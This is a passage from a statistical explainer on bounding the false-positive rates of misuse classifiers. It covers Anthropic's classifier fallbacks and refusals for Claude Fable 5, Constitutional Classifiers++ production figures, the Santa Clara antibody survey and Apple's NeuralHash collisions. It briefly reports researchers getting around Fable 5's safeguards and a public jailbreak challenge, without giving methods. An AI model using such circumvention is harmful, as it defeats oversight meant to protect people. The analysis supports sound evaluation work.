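compared with 3 / n for a single 95% bound. For the coding stratum, with its one alarm, the spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(1−0.05/3, 2, 1999). The last two columns of the table show what each stratum adds to the overall bound, first with the usual shares and then after a news event that raises nuclear policy from 0.1% of benign traffic to 2% and lowers ordinary chat to 93.1% (own calculation):

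| Stratum | Usual share | Alarms in test | Upper bound | Adds, usual traffic | Adds, after news event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95% | 0 of 20,000 | 0.020% | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| Coding | 4.9% | 1 of 2,000 | 0.30% | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Nuclear policy | 0.1% | 0 of 80 | 5.0% | 0.005% | 0.100% |
| Total | | | | 0.039% | 0.134% |

With the usual shares, the service's FPR is at most about 0.04%, and the poorly tested nuclear stratum adds little to that bound because it is so rare. After the news event, the bound more than triples, even though the classifier has not changed and nobody has observed a new false alarm. Three quarters of the new bound comes from those 80 conversations.

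A tester who pooled the three samples would miss this. One alarm in 22,080 cases gives an upper bound of 0.021%, but that bound describes the mix of conversations in the test, so it doesn't change with the news. A classifier that fires on 3% of nuclear policy conversations has a 9% chance of raising no alarm on 80 of them. After the event, false alarms on those conversations alone would give the service an FPR of 0.06% (own calculation).

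The table also shows that testing more conversations about nuclear policy would help more than testing more ordinary chats. If none raised an alarm, another 1,920 conversations about nuclear policy would lower the bound after the event from 0.134% to 0.038%, while another 20,000 ordinary chats would lower it only to 0.124% (own calculation).

The stratified bound is somewhat too high, as sums of upper bounds usually are. The more serious error is a bound that is too low, which can happen if either of two assumptions fails. The calculation treats the shares as known, so a tester who expects them to change should use the highest plausible share for the strata with the highest bounds. It also assumes that the 80 test conversations are a random sample of all benign conversations about nuclear policy. If all 80 were textbook questions about arms treaties, they would provide little evidence of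 how often the classifier flags users who ask what last night's air strike hit.

Testers can also divide traffic by whether a prompt contains explicit instructions, such as asking the model to play a role. DeBERTa fired on 59% of the public hard negatives that contained such instructions and on 25% of the others. Both groups were about security and related topics, so stratifying by topic alone would have grouped them together.

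### When nobody knows the mix

A developer who sells a classifier to other companies may not know what their traffic looks like. Two assumptions still allow a bound.

The more cautious approach is to apply the highest bound of any stratum to all traffic. The FPR of any mix of the tested strata is a weighted average of their FPRs, so it cannot exceed the highest one. The tester does not need to split the error probability across strata, because the claim can fail only if the bound for the stratum with the highest true rate is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the example, nuclear policy has the highest bound, and its ordinary 95% bound for 0 alarms in 80 cases is 3.7%.

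That bound would hold even for a customer who discusses only nuclear policy, such as an arms control institute. It is far too pessimistic for a general chatbot, at 94 times the stratified bound for the usual mix (own calculation), and it is that high only because the nuclear sample is small. The worst-stratum bound is most useful when the developer has tested every stratum thoroughly, or wants to promise a maximum rate to each customer and not just an average across customers.

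The other assumption limits how far the mix can shift. Let s_j be the share of stratum j in the test, and suppose that no kind of case is more than G times as common in use as in the test, so that w_j ≤ G · s_j for every j. Then

FPR in use = Σ w_j p_j ≤ G · Σ s_j p_j = G × FPR in the test mix.

The tester multiplies the bound from the pooled test by G. In the example, nuclear policy makes up 0.36% of test cases and 2% of benign traffic after the news event, a ratio of 5.5. No other stratum has a higher ratio, so G is 5.5 and the bound is 5.5 × 0.021%, or about 0.12%. With the usual shares, G is only 1.05 and the bound is 0.023% (own calculation). Both bounds are a little lower than the stratified ones because this method does not split the error probability.

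If the shares are unknown, the developer has to use judgement to choose G. A developer who believes that no kind of conversation will be more than ten times as common in a customer's traffic as in the test could quote a bound of 0.21%. This bound is too pessimistic if the classifier rarely fires on the kinds that become more common. For example, the share of homework questions, on which the classifier rarely fires, might triple at the start of a school year. G would then be at least 3, which triples the bound, although the actual FPR would hardly change and might even fall.

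Both assumptions are too optimistic if real traffic includes a kind of case that the test left out. The false-positive rate on that kind may be higher than in the worst tested stratum, and no finite G is large enough, because the new kind has a share of zero in the test. This can happen to any detector. For example, NeuralHash, which Apple designed to recognise known images of child abuse, could behave differently on close-ups of faces than on a general collection of photographs. A developer can reduce the risk by looking for unfamiliar kinds of traffic after launch, but cannot calculate it from the test results.

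### Claude Fable 5

At launch, Claude Fable 5 handed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but independent testers using their own questions saw very different rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, reported about 35%.

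Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives no percentage but describes a high rate of refusals, especially in those two fields, and names four affected tests. One is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On its hardest subset, Fable 5 scored 56% when refusals counted as failures and 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5 refused them, so the refusal rate was at least that high (own calculation).

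Different mixes of traffic can explain the whole range. If the classifiers fired in nearly every session that touched on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and hardly ever elsewhere, a trigger rate below 5% would mean that fewer than about 5% of sessions touched on these subjects (own calculation). The units also differ, since Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions and the others are shares of test questions or tasks. All of these are flag rates, but exam questions are harmless to ask, so under a harm standard nearly all of the refusals in Vals AI's tests were false positives.

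Anthropic knowingly chose a high false-positive rate for cybersecurity requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. The margin makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through. It also limits the damage from small jailbreaks (tricks for getting around the safeguards), because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

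In the developer guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) describe the safeguards as tuned first for robustness. They present the fallback on every biology and cybersecurity topic as a way to release the model's other abilities sooner. A random sample of sessions would have been a poor test of such a system, because it would have shown a tolerable average even though a biologist could expect most requests to go to the weaker model.

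The rates also changed with each new version of the safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June, after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. This means the FPR rose in the coding stratum from the earlier example, so a bound from the June version would no longer hold.

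In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. Anthropic reports that, in its own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or coursework, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

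According to Anthropic's help page, the new classifier arrived on August 6 in the company's own apps and on its developer platform, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow. A tester who measured Fable 5's false positives that week could have got different results on different platforms.

The 85% reduction is also an average, and it depends on the mix of users. For example, 100 biology fallbacks before the update might include 90 on everyday health and study questions and 10 on professional research. If the update removed all but 5 of the first group and none of the second, 15 would remain, a reduction of 85%. At a research institute with the proportions reversed, the same update would reduce fallbacks by only about 9% (own calculation).

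Tests of Fable 5.1, released in September, suggest that professional users continued to meet frequent blocks. LatchBio, a biology software company, recorded refusals on all of its long tasks and on nearly all tasks in its biosecurity and therapeutics tests. The refusals clustered in dual-use areas such as pathogen biology, so Anthropic would presumably count many of them as correct. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), 23 of 267 tasks (8.6%) in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which AI agents work at a computer's command line, needed help from a fallback model. The tasks in that test cover far more than biology and hacking.

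## Treating every alarm in real traffic as false

Real traffic is unlabeled, but a tester can still use it to get an upper bound on the false-positive rate by assuming that every alarm is false. The tester can include millions of cases this way without checking whether any of them is benign.

### A ceiling without labels

Every alarm comes from either a misuse case or a benign one, so

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

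The first term cannot be negative. Dropping it gives

FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − base rate).

The tester does not know the base rate of misuse, but it barely affects the ceiling on the FPR when misuse is rare. With a flag rate of 0.05%, the ceiling is 0.05005% if 0.1% of traffic is misuse and 0.056% if 10% is. If the classifier is at least as likely to flag misuse as benign traffic, the tester can ignore the base rate and use the flag rate itself as the ceiling, because the flag rate is a weighted average of the FPR and a detection rate that is at least as high.

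In the hypothetical service with 1,089 alarms in 100,000 requests, treating every alarm as false gives a ceiling of 1.09% on the FPR. The true FPR is 1%, which is close to the ceiling because most of the alarms are false. For a better classifier, the ceiling is looser relative to the true FPR. If the classifier caught the same 90 misuse cases and never fired on a benign request, the ceiling would be 0.09% even though the FPR was zero, and more of the same traffic would not lower it.

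The same equation gives a floor. A classifier cannot detect more than 100% of misuse, so

FPR ≥ (flag rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate).

The lower bound on the false-positive rate (FPR) is useful when a classifier fires far more often than misuse can plausibly occur. Sharma and colleagues built an early prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If at most 1% of that traffic was misuse, the prototype's FPR was between 43.4% and 44.4% (own calculation).

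A low ceiling on the FPR for a whole service doesn't rule out a high FPR for small groups of users. If a kind of conversation makes up a share w of benign traffic, its FPR can be as high as the overall ceiling divided by w. For example, if conversations about nuclear policy make up 0.1% of benign traffic, a classifier with an overall flag rate of 0.05% could be flagging half of them.

### Anthropic's figures from production

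The 0.05% flag rate of Constitutional Classifiers++ is a ceiling of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and published it in January 2026. The system's first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations while the model writes an answer. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. If at most 0.1% of the traffic was misuse, the probe's own FPR was between 5.4% and 5.5%, so almost everything it escalated was harmless (own calculation). Under the same assumption, the complete system's FPR could be anywhere from zero to 0.05%, because misuse could account for all of its alarms.

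The paper also compares the system with three predecessors:

| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Computing cost, first system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 0.009 | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier (production version) | 0.050% | 0.005 | 3.5 |

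Each refusal rate is an upper bound on a classifier's FPR, so the four classifiers may rank differently by FPR than by refusal rate. The production version refuses 14 more queries per 100,000 than the two-stage cascade. Those extra refusals could be false alarms, or misuse that the cascade would have missed. The red-teaming results are consistent with the second explanation, but only labels could show which is right, and the paper's main text reports none. It also doesn't give the number of queries behind the 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues did find that the probe, tested on its own, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

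The team set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They set the cascade's second stage to the same rate when it was used alone, and also tested the components of the production version at that rate. The team chose this rate rather than measuring it. Treating it as a false-positive rate again assumes the worst case, that every refusal is false, since some WildChat conversations may be misuse.

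Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". In the paper, it is a share of all queries, so "at most about 0.05% of harmless queries" would be accurate. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original system, based on comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. Measured by query on production traffic, the drop from the team's version of the earlier design is 32% (own calculation).

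The 0.38% is the rise in refusals when Sharma and colleagues added the classifiers to the model, not a flag rate. In their sample of 5,000 conversations, it amounts to about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's announcement of that system describes the increase as not statistically significant, which means that chance could have produced a difference of that size, though the classifiers may still have caused extra refusals.

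A rise in refusals is also a weaker guarantee than a flag rate, because it leaves out false positives on harmless questions that the model would have refused anyway. The classifiers' FPR in that sample could therefore have been higher than 0.38%. Sharma and colleagues report that the rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions, as one would expect of classifiers that look for chemical weapons.

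### Labelling a sample of the alarms

The ceiling treats all alarms as false, and a tester can lower it by finding out how many really are. This takes far less work than labelling traffic, because only the alarms need a label. The labels give the classifier's precision, and then

FPR = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − base rate).

Suppose a classifier fires on 500 of 1 million requests, a flag rate of 0.05%. Reviewers label a random sample of 100 alarms and find that 40 are false. If we treat the share of benign requests (1 − base rate) as 1, the estimated FPR is 0.05% × 0.4, or 0.020%.

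Both factors are uncertain. To keep the total error at 5%, the tester can allow 2.5% for each and calculate two exact (Clopper-Pearson) bounds. The flag rate is then at most 0.0546%, and the share of false alarms at most 50.3%. Their product, 0.027%, is the upper bound on the FPR. The table compares it with the bounds from other audits of the same 500 alarms (own calculation):

| Labels | Upper bound on the FPR |
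|---|---|
| None | 0.054% |
| 100 alarms, 40 of them false | 0.027% |
| All 500 alarms, 200 of them false | 0.022% |
| 100 alarms, none of them false | 0.002% |

Labelling the first 100 alarms halves the upper bound on the false-positive rate, and labelling the other 400 lowers it only a little more. If the true rate is 0.020%, a tester using only cases known to be benign would need about 140,000 of them to reach a bound of 0.027%. Labelling helps most when nearly all alarms are correct, because the bound that treats every alarm as false is then furthest above the true rate.

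If the estimate only needs to cover false alarms in that month, the flag rate is known and the bound falls to 0.024%. The larger figure applies if the month is a sample from a longer period under the same conditions. Both bounds assume that alarms are independent. If the 500 alarms came from 50 accounts, the uncertainty would be greater, and the reviewers should sample accounts before they sample alarms.

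The sample has to be random. A sample of alarms that users appealed would probably contain too many false ones, and a sample of the highest-scoring alarms too few. Reviewers who want to look more closely at high-scoring alarms can sample them separately and weight the results by the number of alarms in each group.

### Whether the alarms show any misuse

A developer also can't conclude from the alarms alone that misuse is taking place. The flag rate includes both detected misuse and false alarms, so it is only an upper limit on the rate of each. To show that misuse exists, the developer needs more alarms than the classifier's mistakes could plausibly produce.

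Suppose a classifier has passed 10,000 benign accounts without an alarm, which gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its FPR. The developer runs it on 10,000 real accounts and gets 5 alarms. At an FPR of 0.03%, there would be 3 false alarms on average, and the chance of 5 or more is

1 − e^(−3) · (1 + 3 + 3²/2 + 3³/6 + 3⁴/24) ≈ 0.18.

The formula uses the Poisson distribution, which closely approximates the binomial for rare events. A classifier could produce these 5 alarms by mistake without contradicting its test result. The probability of at least that many false alarms drops below 5% only at 7 alarms, where it is 3.3% (own calculation). Since the bound may be too low up to 5% of the time, the total risk of wrongly announcing misuse at 7 alarms is up to about 8%.

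The 0.18 is the probability of at least 5 alarms if there is no misuse and the FPR is as high as the test allows, not the probability that all 5 alarms are false. If the FPR were 0.003%, 5 false alarms in 10,000 accounts would be almost impossible.

When the original test counts are available, comparing them directly with the counts from real traffic gives a sharper answer, because it avoids putting a deliberately high rate into a second calculation. If there were no misuse and the two groups of accounts were otherwise alike, each alarm would be equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that all 5 would fall among the real accounts is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This is a simple case of Fisher's exact test. The result depends heavily on the two groups being alike, and benign test accounts often differ from real ones.

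### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Epidemiologists argued over this problem in April 2020. *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) reported testing 3,330 volunteers for antibodies to the new coronavirus. Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%. After weighting the sample to resemble the county's population and adjusting for test errors, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, well below other estimates at the time.

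The conclusion depended on the test's false-positive rate. Of 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, 2 had tested positive, a rate of 0.5%. That rate would explain about 17 of the survey's 50 positive results. But the upper bound for 2 in 401 is 1.56%, which would produce 52 false positives in 3,330 people, more than the survey found. Comparing the two groups directly gives a similar answer. If nobody in the survey had been infected, 2 or fewer of the 52 positives across both groups would still have come from the pre-pandemic samples about 7% of the time (own calculation).

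Bendavid and colleagues warned that if the FPR were above 2.1%, their estimate would fall below 1% and its interval would include zero. In the raw data, an FPR of just 1.5% would account for every positive result. Their threshold was higher because they corrected for test errors only after weighting had raised the positive rate from 1.5% to 2.8%.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey, starting from the flag-rate equation. Solved for the base rate, which here is the share of people with antibodies, it becomes

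base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (detection rate − FPR).

With a detection rate of 80%, the survey's 1.5% positive rate implies that 1.3% of the participants had antibodies if the FPR is 0.5%, 0.6% if it is 1%, and none if it is 1.5% (the last two figures are own calculations). Gelman and Carpenter treated all three unknown rates as uncertain and obtained a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate. They concluded that the original interval did not correctly account for the uncertainty in the test's false-positive rate.

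The Stanford team responded with more control data. Its revised version of April 27 drew on 13 studies of the test's false-positive rate, according to Chance's *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*. The final article, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), combines 14 such studies and puts the rate between 0.3% and 0.8%. Even 0.8% would produce only about 27 false positives in the survey, so the other positive results would be strong evidence of infections. The article estimates that 1.2% of participants had antibodies (interval 0.7% to 1.8%), or 2.8% after weighting.

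This narrow range for the FPR assumes that the test had the same error rate in every study. Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis by the statistician Will Fithian showing that the control data do not fit a single rate. Once he let the rate vary between studies, the survey no longer ruled out an infection rate of zero. Gelman and Carpenter used a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own error rates but these tend to be similar. Their interval for the FPR in the survey was 0.1% to 1.3%, and a rate at the upper end would account for 43 of the 50 positive results. Their interval for the infection rate was 0.1% to 2.1%.

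That result depends on how much the error rates may vary. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed more variation, the interval widened to between 0 and 16%. The upper end is so high because only three studies had measured the detection rate, and a test that detects few infections could have missed most of them. Gelman and Carpenter objected that the survey could not distinguish a rate near zero from the claimed rate, though they did not believe that the infection rate was zero.

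Testing more people in Santa Clara would not have settled the dispute, because the main uncertainty was about the test. Another survey from the same weeks was easier to interpret because it found so few positives. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports one positive among 1,000 blood donors (0.1%) and one among 387 hospital patients (0.26%) in the San Francisco Bay Area. One positive in 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.47% on the positive rate among donors. Neither the test's FPR nor the share of donors with detectable antibodies can be much higher than that. The donors and patients were not a random sample of the region either, so the result does not refute the Santa Clara estimate.

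For misuse classifiers, the warning applies to anyone who pools benign test sets from several sources. The false-positive rate of Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector varied far more between public collections than the antibody test's did between studies. The best controls come from the same service and period as the traffic that raised the alarms, and have the same format.

### Mislabelled alarms, attacks and changing traffic

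Labelling errors make an audit's estimate less accurate. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) explains that when the reference used to judge a medical test is imperfect, a study measures only how often the test agrees with the reference, and the true error rates can often only be bounded. Suppose the reviewers in the example above mistake one false alarm in five for misuse and never make the opposite mistake. The 40 false alarms they found would then correspond to about 50 actual false alarms, and the estimated FPR would rise from 0.020% to 0.025%, with its upper bound rising from 0.027% to 0.034% (own calculation). Even if nobody knows how often the reviewers are wrong, the ceiling of 0.054% still holds, because it uses no labels.

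A surge of attacks raises the flag rate even if the classifier makes no more mistakes than before. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to break a demonstration version of its classifiers, and 13,960 users had more than 800,000 chats. The flag rate from that week would have been a nearly useless ceiling on the FPR, since many of the users were trying to set off or evade the alarm. If only 1,000 detected attacks joined the million requests in the audit example, the flag rate and the ceiling would both triple to 0.15%. Labelling a sample of the new alarms is safer than deleting the traffic that looks hostile, because deletion could remove false alarms as well.

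Users also change their behaviour when a classifier starts to block them. A harmless user may rephrase a blocked question several times and set off an alarm each time. Others may take their work to a different service, which lowers the flag rate without making the classifier more accurate. If 40% of false alarms came from toxicologists and all of them left, the number of false alarms would fall by 40%, but a toxicologist who returned would set off as many as before. Shadow deployment avoids this problem while it lasts, because users never learn of the verdicts. But its results describe how people behave without the blocks, so the tester has to repeat the measurement after launch.

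Even a flag rate from millions of requests describes only the period in which the tester collected them. The month that Cunningham and colleagues studied included the Christmas holidays, when fewer students and researchers may have been asking about chemistry and biology. The methods for changing mixes also apply here. If no kind of benign conversation becomes more than three times as common as it was that month, the system's FPR can be at most three times the ceiling, or 0.15% (own calculation). A new model, a new kind of file or a change to the classifier would require a new measurement.

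## Apple's calculation of a one-in-a-trillion error rate per account

An operator that waits for several alarms before acting on an account will wrongly flag far fewer accounts than one that acts on the first. Apple relied on this in August 2021, when it announced a plan to search photos that customers upload to its iCloud storage service for known images of child sexual abuse. It promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

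No test could confirm the one-in-a-trillion figure directly. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 trillion innocent accounts without a false alarm, but Apple had just over 1.5 billion users, according to *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a blog post by a co-founder of the computer vision company Roboflow. Apple calculated the figure instead, so it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022 after strong criticism over privacy and security.

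### NeuralHash and the premises

NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's appearance. A neural network reduces the image to a list of numbers, and a fixed matrix turns the list into 96 bits. Resizing, cropping or compressing a picture should leave its fingerprint unchanged, while different pictures should have different fingerprints. NeuralHash checks only whether an image is the same as one in a database, whose fingerprints come from child safety organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) points out that NeuralHash is not a classifier, since it cannot identify what a new image shows.

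Apple's plan would have flagged an account only after multiple matches. The user's device would attach an encrypted voucher to each photo, and every matching voucher would contain one share of a key. Apple's servers could assemble the key and read the matching vouchers only when an account had enough shares. A second hash would then check low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and human reviewers would look at those that passed. If the reviewers confirmed the finding, Apple would disable the account and report the user.

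The promise of one in a trillion concerns the step before the second hash and the review. It rests on six premises:

1. Apple compared 100 million photos that showed no child abuse with fingerprints from NCMEC's collection, and 3 matched by mistake.
2. In a separate test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, none matched.
3. As a worst case, Apple assumed that one photo in a million would match by mistake.
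4. It assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest one that any customer had.
5. It would flag an account only at 30 matches.
6. False matches are independent of one another. Apple did not write this premise down, but a calculation of this kind needs it.

### From photos to accounts

Suppose a library contains n photos, and each matches by mistake with probability p, independently of the others. The number of false matches K then approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = n · p, and the chance of at least 30 is

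P(K ≥ 30) = Σ e^(−λ) · λ^i / i!, summed over i = 30, 31, 32, …

With a false-match rate of one in a million per photo, a library of 5.77 million photos has 5.77 false matches on average. The chance of exactly 30 is 8.0 × 10⁻¹³, and the chance of 30 or more is 9.9 × 10⁻¹³, just under one in a trillion. Under these assumptions, the error rate Apple promised therefore holds for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos (own calculation).

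Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* reconstructs the argument the same way and calls the procedure fairly reasonable, provided nobody deliberately forges matching images. The post notes that one could work backwards to the library size Apple assumed, but does not do so. A threshold of 29 would be enough for libraries of up to 5.4 million photos. If 30 was the lowest threshold that met the target, Apple assumed a library of between 5.4 and 5.8 million photos (own calculation). Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021) specify in *The Apple PSI System* that the servers can read the vouchers only when the number of matches exceeds the threshold. On that reading, an account needs 31 matches, and the upper limit on library size rises to 6.2 million photos.

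### How well the tests support the assumed rate

Three false matches in 100 million photos give an upper bound of 7.8 in 100 million, about a thirteenth of the assumed worst case of one in a million (own calculation). That worst case is 33 times the measured rate, less than the two orders of magnitude Apple describes, but the margin is still comfortable for photos like those in the test.

The test on adult images gives much weaker support. Pornographic images of adults are the hard negatives, since they probably resemble the images in the database more than holiday pictures do. Finding no matches in 500,000 images only bounds the rate at 6 in a million, which is six times Apple's worst case. The test therefore does not show that the worst case holds for a collection of such images.

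For ordinary libraries, this makes no practical difference. The table gives the lowest threshold that keeps the risk for an account below one in a trillion, at Apple's assumed rate and at the upper bound from the adult images (own calculation):

| Photos in the library | Threshold at 1 in a million | Threshold at 6 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 13 |
| 1 million | 15 | 31 |
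| 5.77 million | 30 | 84 |

Apple based its single threshold for all accounts on the largest library, so a typical customer has a large extra margin. An account with 100,000 photos would stay within the one-in-a-trillion limit at any per-image false-match rate up to 58 in a million. At a rate of 6 in a million, only collections of more than about 960,000 adult images would exceed the limit. At that rate, an account with 5.77 million such images would reach 30 false matches about 80% of the time (own calculation).

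In Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis also argues that 100 million photos is not a large sample for a system of this scale, noting that WhatsApp users were already sharing 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017. At Apple's measured rate, that many photos would produce about 135 false matches a day (own calculation). But these matches would be spread across different accounts, and 100 million photos are enough to put a low upper bound on the rate.

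Her other two objections are stronger. Apple disclosed almost nothing about which photos it tested, and NeuralHash may produce false matches more often for some kinds of image than for others. Apple also did not disclose the size of the database. Doubling the number of fingerprints roughly doubles a photo's chance of a false match, so the measured rate applies only to a database as large as the one in the test. Apple planned to include only fingerprints submitted by at least two organisations under different governments, which would probably have made the initial database smaller than NCMEC's own. Later additions would then have raised the false-match rate.

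### Photos that match together

The sixth premise matters far more than the exact rate. People take several shots of the same scene, and NeuralHash is designed to give near-identical pictures the same fingerprint. If one shot in a burst matches by mistake, the others with that fingerprint also match.

The protocol counts each of these shots separately. As Bhowmick and colleagues describe it, the threshold applies to the number of photo identifiers, not the number of different fingerprints. Each upload gets its own random identifier, even if its fingerprint is the same as another photo's. A burst of 30 shots with one shared fingerprint could therefore take an account from no matches to 30 at once.

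Suppose a library of 100,000 photos consists entirely of such bursts. It then contains 3,333 bursts, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. The probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,333 ≈ 0.33%.

The rate per photo is still one in a million, but the risk for the account is about 3 billion times higher than Apple promised. Smaller groups of identical fingerprints are less dangerous, as the table shows for the same library (own calculation):

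| Photos that match together | Groups in the library | Matching groups needed | Risk of 30 false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 5 | 20,000 | 6 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 15 | 6,667 | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 | 3,333 | 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |

Apple's one-in-a-trillion promise holds for groups of five but not groups of ten. A single set of 30 shots that share a fingerprint is enough to break it, because the customer then has a risk of at least one in a million, whatever else is in the library. The promise would still fail at the lower measured rate of 3 in 100 million, where the library of 30-shot bursts would have a risk of about 0.01%.

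Real bursts are probably less uniform than this. People move between shots, and NeuralHash often gives similar pictures different fingerprints, at least for pictures of faces, so a burst of 30 might split into several small groups. Nobody has published how large these groups are in real libraries, so the true risk could lie anywhere between the extremes in the table. Apple did not state whether its three false matches came from unrelated photos. If they were three shots of one scene, the test would have been evidence that false matches can occur in groups.

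Counting distinct fingerprints instead of photos would remove most of the problem, because a burst of photos that share one fingerprint would count as a single match.

### Collisions between faces

Lewis's suspicion that NeuralHash does not treat all images alike turned out to be right. At the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, reported tests on six types of image, with 202,599 images of each. One set contained no people. The others came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, in its original form and with different kinds of blurring. The two cryptographers looked for false collisions, meaning visibly different images with exactly the same fingerprint. They also counted how often NeuralHash failed to give the same fingerprint to duplicates and near-duplicates, of which the collection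 contains at least 4,629:

| Type of image | False collisions | Images hashed before the first | Similar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | – | – |
| Faces | 12 | 2^16.1 (about 70,000) | 65% |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 2^15.2 (about 38,000) | 66% |
| Faces, only the face blurred | 6 | 2^16.1 (about 70,000) | 77% |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | 2^12.6 (about 6,200) | 58% |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | 2^11.6 (about 3,100) | 47% |

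In an ideal 96-bit fingerprint, each bit is 0 or 1 equally often and independent of the others, so the first collision would come after about 2^48 images, or 280 trillion. NeuralHash comes close to this ideal for images without people. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits take one value more than 65% of the time, and many bits are correlated. Because faces resemble one another, their fingerprints cover only a small part of the possible range. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that NeuralHash tells faces apart no better than an ideal fingerprint of about 31 bits.

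Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple reproduced all of their results, acknowledged the problems and was investigating solutions. Apple's reproduction of the results partly answers an objection it had made to earlier outside tests. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that Apple said the code extracted from its devices was a generic version, not the final one. The two researchers took their main version from an iPhone and also tested a newer one that Apple had put on its Mac computers around the end of 2023. The newer version also produced 12 false collisions among unblurred faces, but more than 1,000 among heavily blurred ones.

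The paper gives a false-positive rate of 0.01% for unblurred faces, and estimates that it would rise to 0.06% for a million images and 5.5% for 100 million. These percentages cannot be compared with Apple's 3 in 100 million, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared every image in a set with every other image in the set, whereas Apple's system compares each photo with a database of fingerprints. Let q be the probability that two different images have the same fingerprint. In a set of N images, each image is compared with N − 1 others, so the fraction that match at least one is roughly N · q, which grows with the set. With a database of D fingerprints, the fraction of photos that falsely match is roughly D · q, however many photos customers upload.

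The 202,599 CelebA faces form 20.5 billion pairs, of which 12 collided, so q is about one in 1.7 billion. If the database held 20,000 fingerprints, and its images and a customer's photos resembled one another as much as the CelebA faces do, about 12 photos in a million would match by mistake, twelve times Apple's worst case. Even at that rate, a threshold of 30 matches would keep the risk of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 490,000 photos, provided the matches were independent (own calculation).

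Apple's own test suggests that false matches are much rarer than this in practice. If only a tenth of its 100 million photos had been comparable portraits, the same calculation would predict about 117 false matches, but Apple found 3. Either the photos or the database must have been more varied than CelebA.

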